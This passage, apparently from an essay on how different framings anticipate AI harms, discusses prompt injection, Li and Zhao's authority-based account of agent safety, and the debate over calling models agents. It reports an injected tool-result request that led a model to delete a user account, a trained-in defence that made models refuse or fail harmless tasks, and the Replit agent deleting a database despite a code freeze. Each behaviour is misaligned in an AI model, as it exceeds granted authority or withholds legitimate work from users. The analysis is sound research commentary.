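Someone who warned about everything would have anticipated every harm in the table, so each framing's rate of false alarms also matters. Nobody has measured that rate, and some apparent false alarms may be warnings about harms that have not happened yet.

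Thinking about dangerous capabilities provides the clearest example. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. It later prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but instead found them advertising dubious medical products.

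People who think in terms of agency have tended to expect dramatic failures. One example is the gatekeeper scenario, in which an AI persuades people to let it out of confinement. In practice, developers connected models to the internet without any model having to persuade them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have often been too optimistic about the speed of progress. They also warn against reading too much into experiments in which a language model wrote that it wanted wealth or did not want to be shut off, because writing about a goal is different from pursuing it.

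Security specialists' warnings are usually correct but often unimportant. In 2021, any GPT-3 application that summarised customers' comments was open to prompt injection, but for most such applications the worst likely result was an odd summary. Acting on every such warning would have made the products less useful for little gain.

Leveson's method produces long lists and does not rank the entries by probability. Asking four questions about each of an assistant's ten tools gives 40 entries before anyone considers combinations. Austin's theory would be worse at singling out risks, because he came to think that practically everything people say does something, even when they are only stating a fact.

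False alarms also differ in their consequences. An unnecessary confirmation step wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while an unnecessary delay to a model's release can set a company back by months. That is a reason to take warnings from security and system safety seriously even when they are often trivial.

### Refusal and permission

In June, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, turned the security framing into an argument against a common way of making models safe. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Li and Zhao argue that this suits content, where the harm is in the text, but not actions, where the harm depends on what the user allowed. If *a* is an action, auth(*a*) the authority it uses and *A* the authority the user granted, then the action stays within its limits when

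auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

The symbol means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the user allowed a booking for Friday, a booking for Saturday falls outside *A*, and no one could tell this from the wording of the booking request.

Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it does what the user wanted, stays within *A*, and does not serve a malicious request or an injected instruction. The usual tests record only whether a request was malicious and whether the model refused it. Suppose two agents tidy a folder, one with a tool that can change only that folder and the other with a tool that can change the user's whole account. Both would pass these tests, although the second used far more authority than it needed.

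In one experiment Li and Zhao describe, a tool result contained a request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against prompt injection deleted the user. That version rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, yet it followed the injected request in 78% of attacks of this kind. They explain that the request contained none of the words the model had learned to associate with attacks.

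The extra training also made models worse at harmless tasks. They failed at the first step in 47–77% of these tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Even leading models without this training used too much authority. The best of them chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests, and fewer than 15% of requests stayed within least privilege from start to finish.

This is partly because narrow tools tend to require more information than broad ones. For example, an agent may need a booking number to cancel one restaurant booking, but not to call a tool that cancels all the user's bookings, which makes the broader tool easier to use.

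Li and Zhao conclude that developers cannot train a model to act safely and need a separate program that holds *A* and checks each action against it. The recommendation is sensible, but several parts of the argument are too strong.

They claim that the text the model receives doesn't include what the user allowed, so training on text could never teach it to stay within those limits. But in their own experiment the original model refused to delete the account, so the text presumably gave some indication of the limits. Lemkin's code freeze was also in the context window, in plain English. His case counts against their explanation, but it supports their remedy because the written rule did not stop the agent.

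The evidence that training makes models less safe is also narrow. All three supporting studies are by Li and various co-authors, and they show only that particular defences failed. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 rarely succeeded in Anthropic's own test. Safeguards outside the model may explain some of that, but it is hard to believe that training contributed nothing. Li and Zhao suggest that external checks are a reason to remove defences from the model itself, which seems rash while nobody has a complete set of such checks.

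Whether text is harmful can depend on its context, so their distinction between content and actions is less clear than it seems. They write that the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. But "I agree with you!" is harmful only as a reply to certain remarks, and a script that guesses passwords is useful to a tester who has the network owner's permission. Missing context has always made refusal less reliable, even when models produced only text.

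External checks are least useful against deliberate misuse. In GTG-1002, the attackers wrote the program around Claude, so they would also have decided what *A* contained, and a checker they controlled would have approved every step. Li and Zhao's third condition rules out malicious requests, but in a case like this it can be met only if the model refuses or the company that runs it notices the misuse. Refusal remains necessary when the user is the attacker.

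### Whether to call a model an agent

The most serious objection to the agency framing is that if a system seems to have intentions and an identity, people may hold it responsible for what it does and lose sight of the developers. Weidinger and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2021, under the heading "accountability shift", and mentioned earlier cases of such "agency washing" in related technologies.

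Bender has continued to press this point. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to sentences like "ChatGPT helps the students", which leave out the people who built and used the system. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott advised naming it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same concern to policy, where human-like terms can draw attention away from developers and institutions.

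In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that it makes no sense to say a model has more or less of it. They add that companies benefit from the idea that models can have more or less agency, because a model is easier to blame the more it looks like an agent.

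The Replit case shows how damaging this could be. "The agent deleted the database" omits Replit's decision to use one database for everything, though it sounds like a complete explanation. The agent's claim that it had panicked made things worse by drawing attention to a program's supposed feelings. If the objection is right, the framing that best anticipates unrequested harm also makes that harm harder to prevent, because it leaves out the people who set the permissions.

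Chan and colleagues anticipated much of this. They agree that developers, companies and regulators should answer for the harm, and compare a developer to an employer, who can be liable for careless hiring even though the employee did the damage. They chose the word "agency" to challenge the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They think people who rule out agency in machines from the start will not notice when they are handing their own decisions to machines.

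Which side is right depends partly on how people assign blame, and there is little evidence about that. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which people tended to hold developers, rather than the AI, responsible, but the survey was about fictional robots. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach are more encouraging. METR and OpenAI wrote at length about what the agents were trying to do, and they still identified causes that people could fix, such as the impossible tasks. But these were expert investigators, and a newspaper reader might get a different impression.

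A legal gap could make the problem worse, whatever word people use. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that companies are putting agents into hospitals and legal work before the law is ready for them, and that wrong outputs there "cannot simply be taken back".

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) avoid part of the dispute by sorting systems into five levels according to what the model's output controls. They still call the systems "agents", but doubt that they have agency, since nobody has shown that they have beliefs or desires. At the lowest level, a program just displays the model's text. At the next three levels, in ascending order, the output chooses between two paths in the program, selects a tool and its settings, and determines whether the program continues. At the highest level, the model writes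 new code and the program runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk increases as people give up control, and that nobody should build systems at the highest level. This is a judgement based on a review of products and research, not on counts of accidents. But people can apply the levels without taking a view about minds, because anyone can check whether a program displays a model's output or runs it. Even if Timaite and Castelle are right that agency is not a quantity, it would still be possible to count the actions that take effect without a person's approval.

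The objection to the word "agent" is therefore a poor excuse for the omissions of 2021, since security and system safety do not depend on the word. Human-sounding language also does not always protect the people responsible. Hardy's term "deputy" sounds at least as human as "agent", and he still proposed changing how the system granted permissions.
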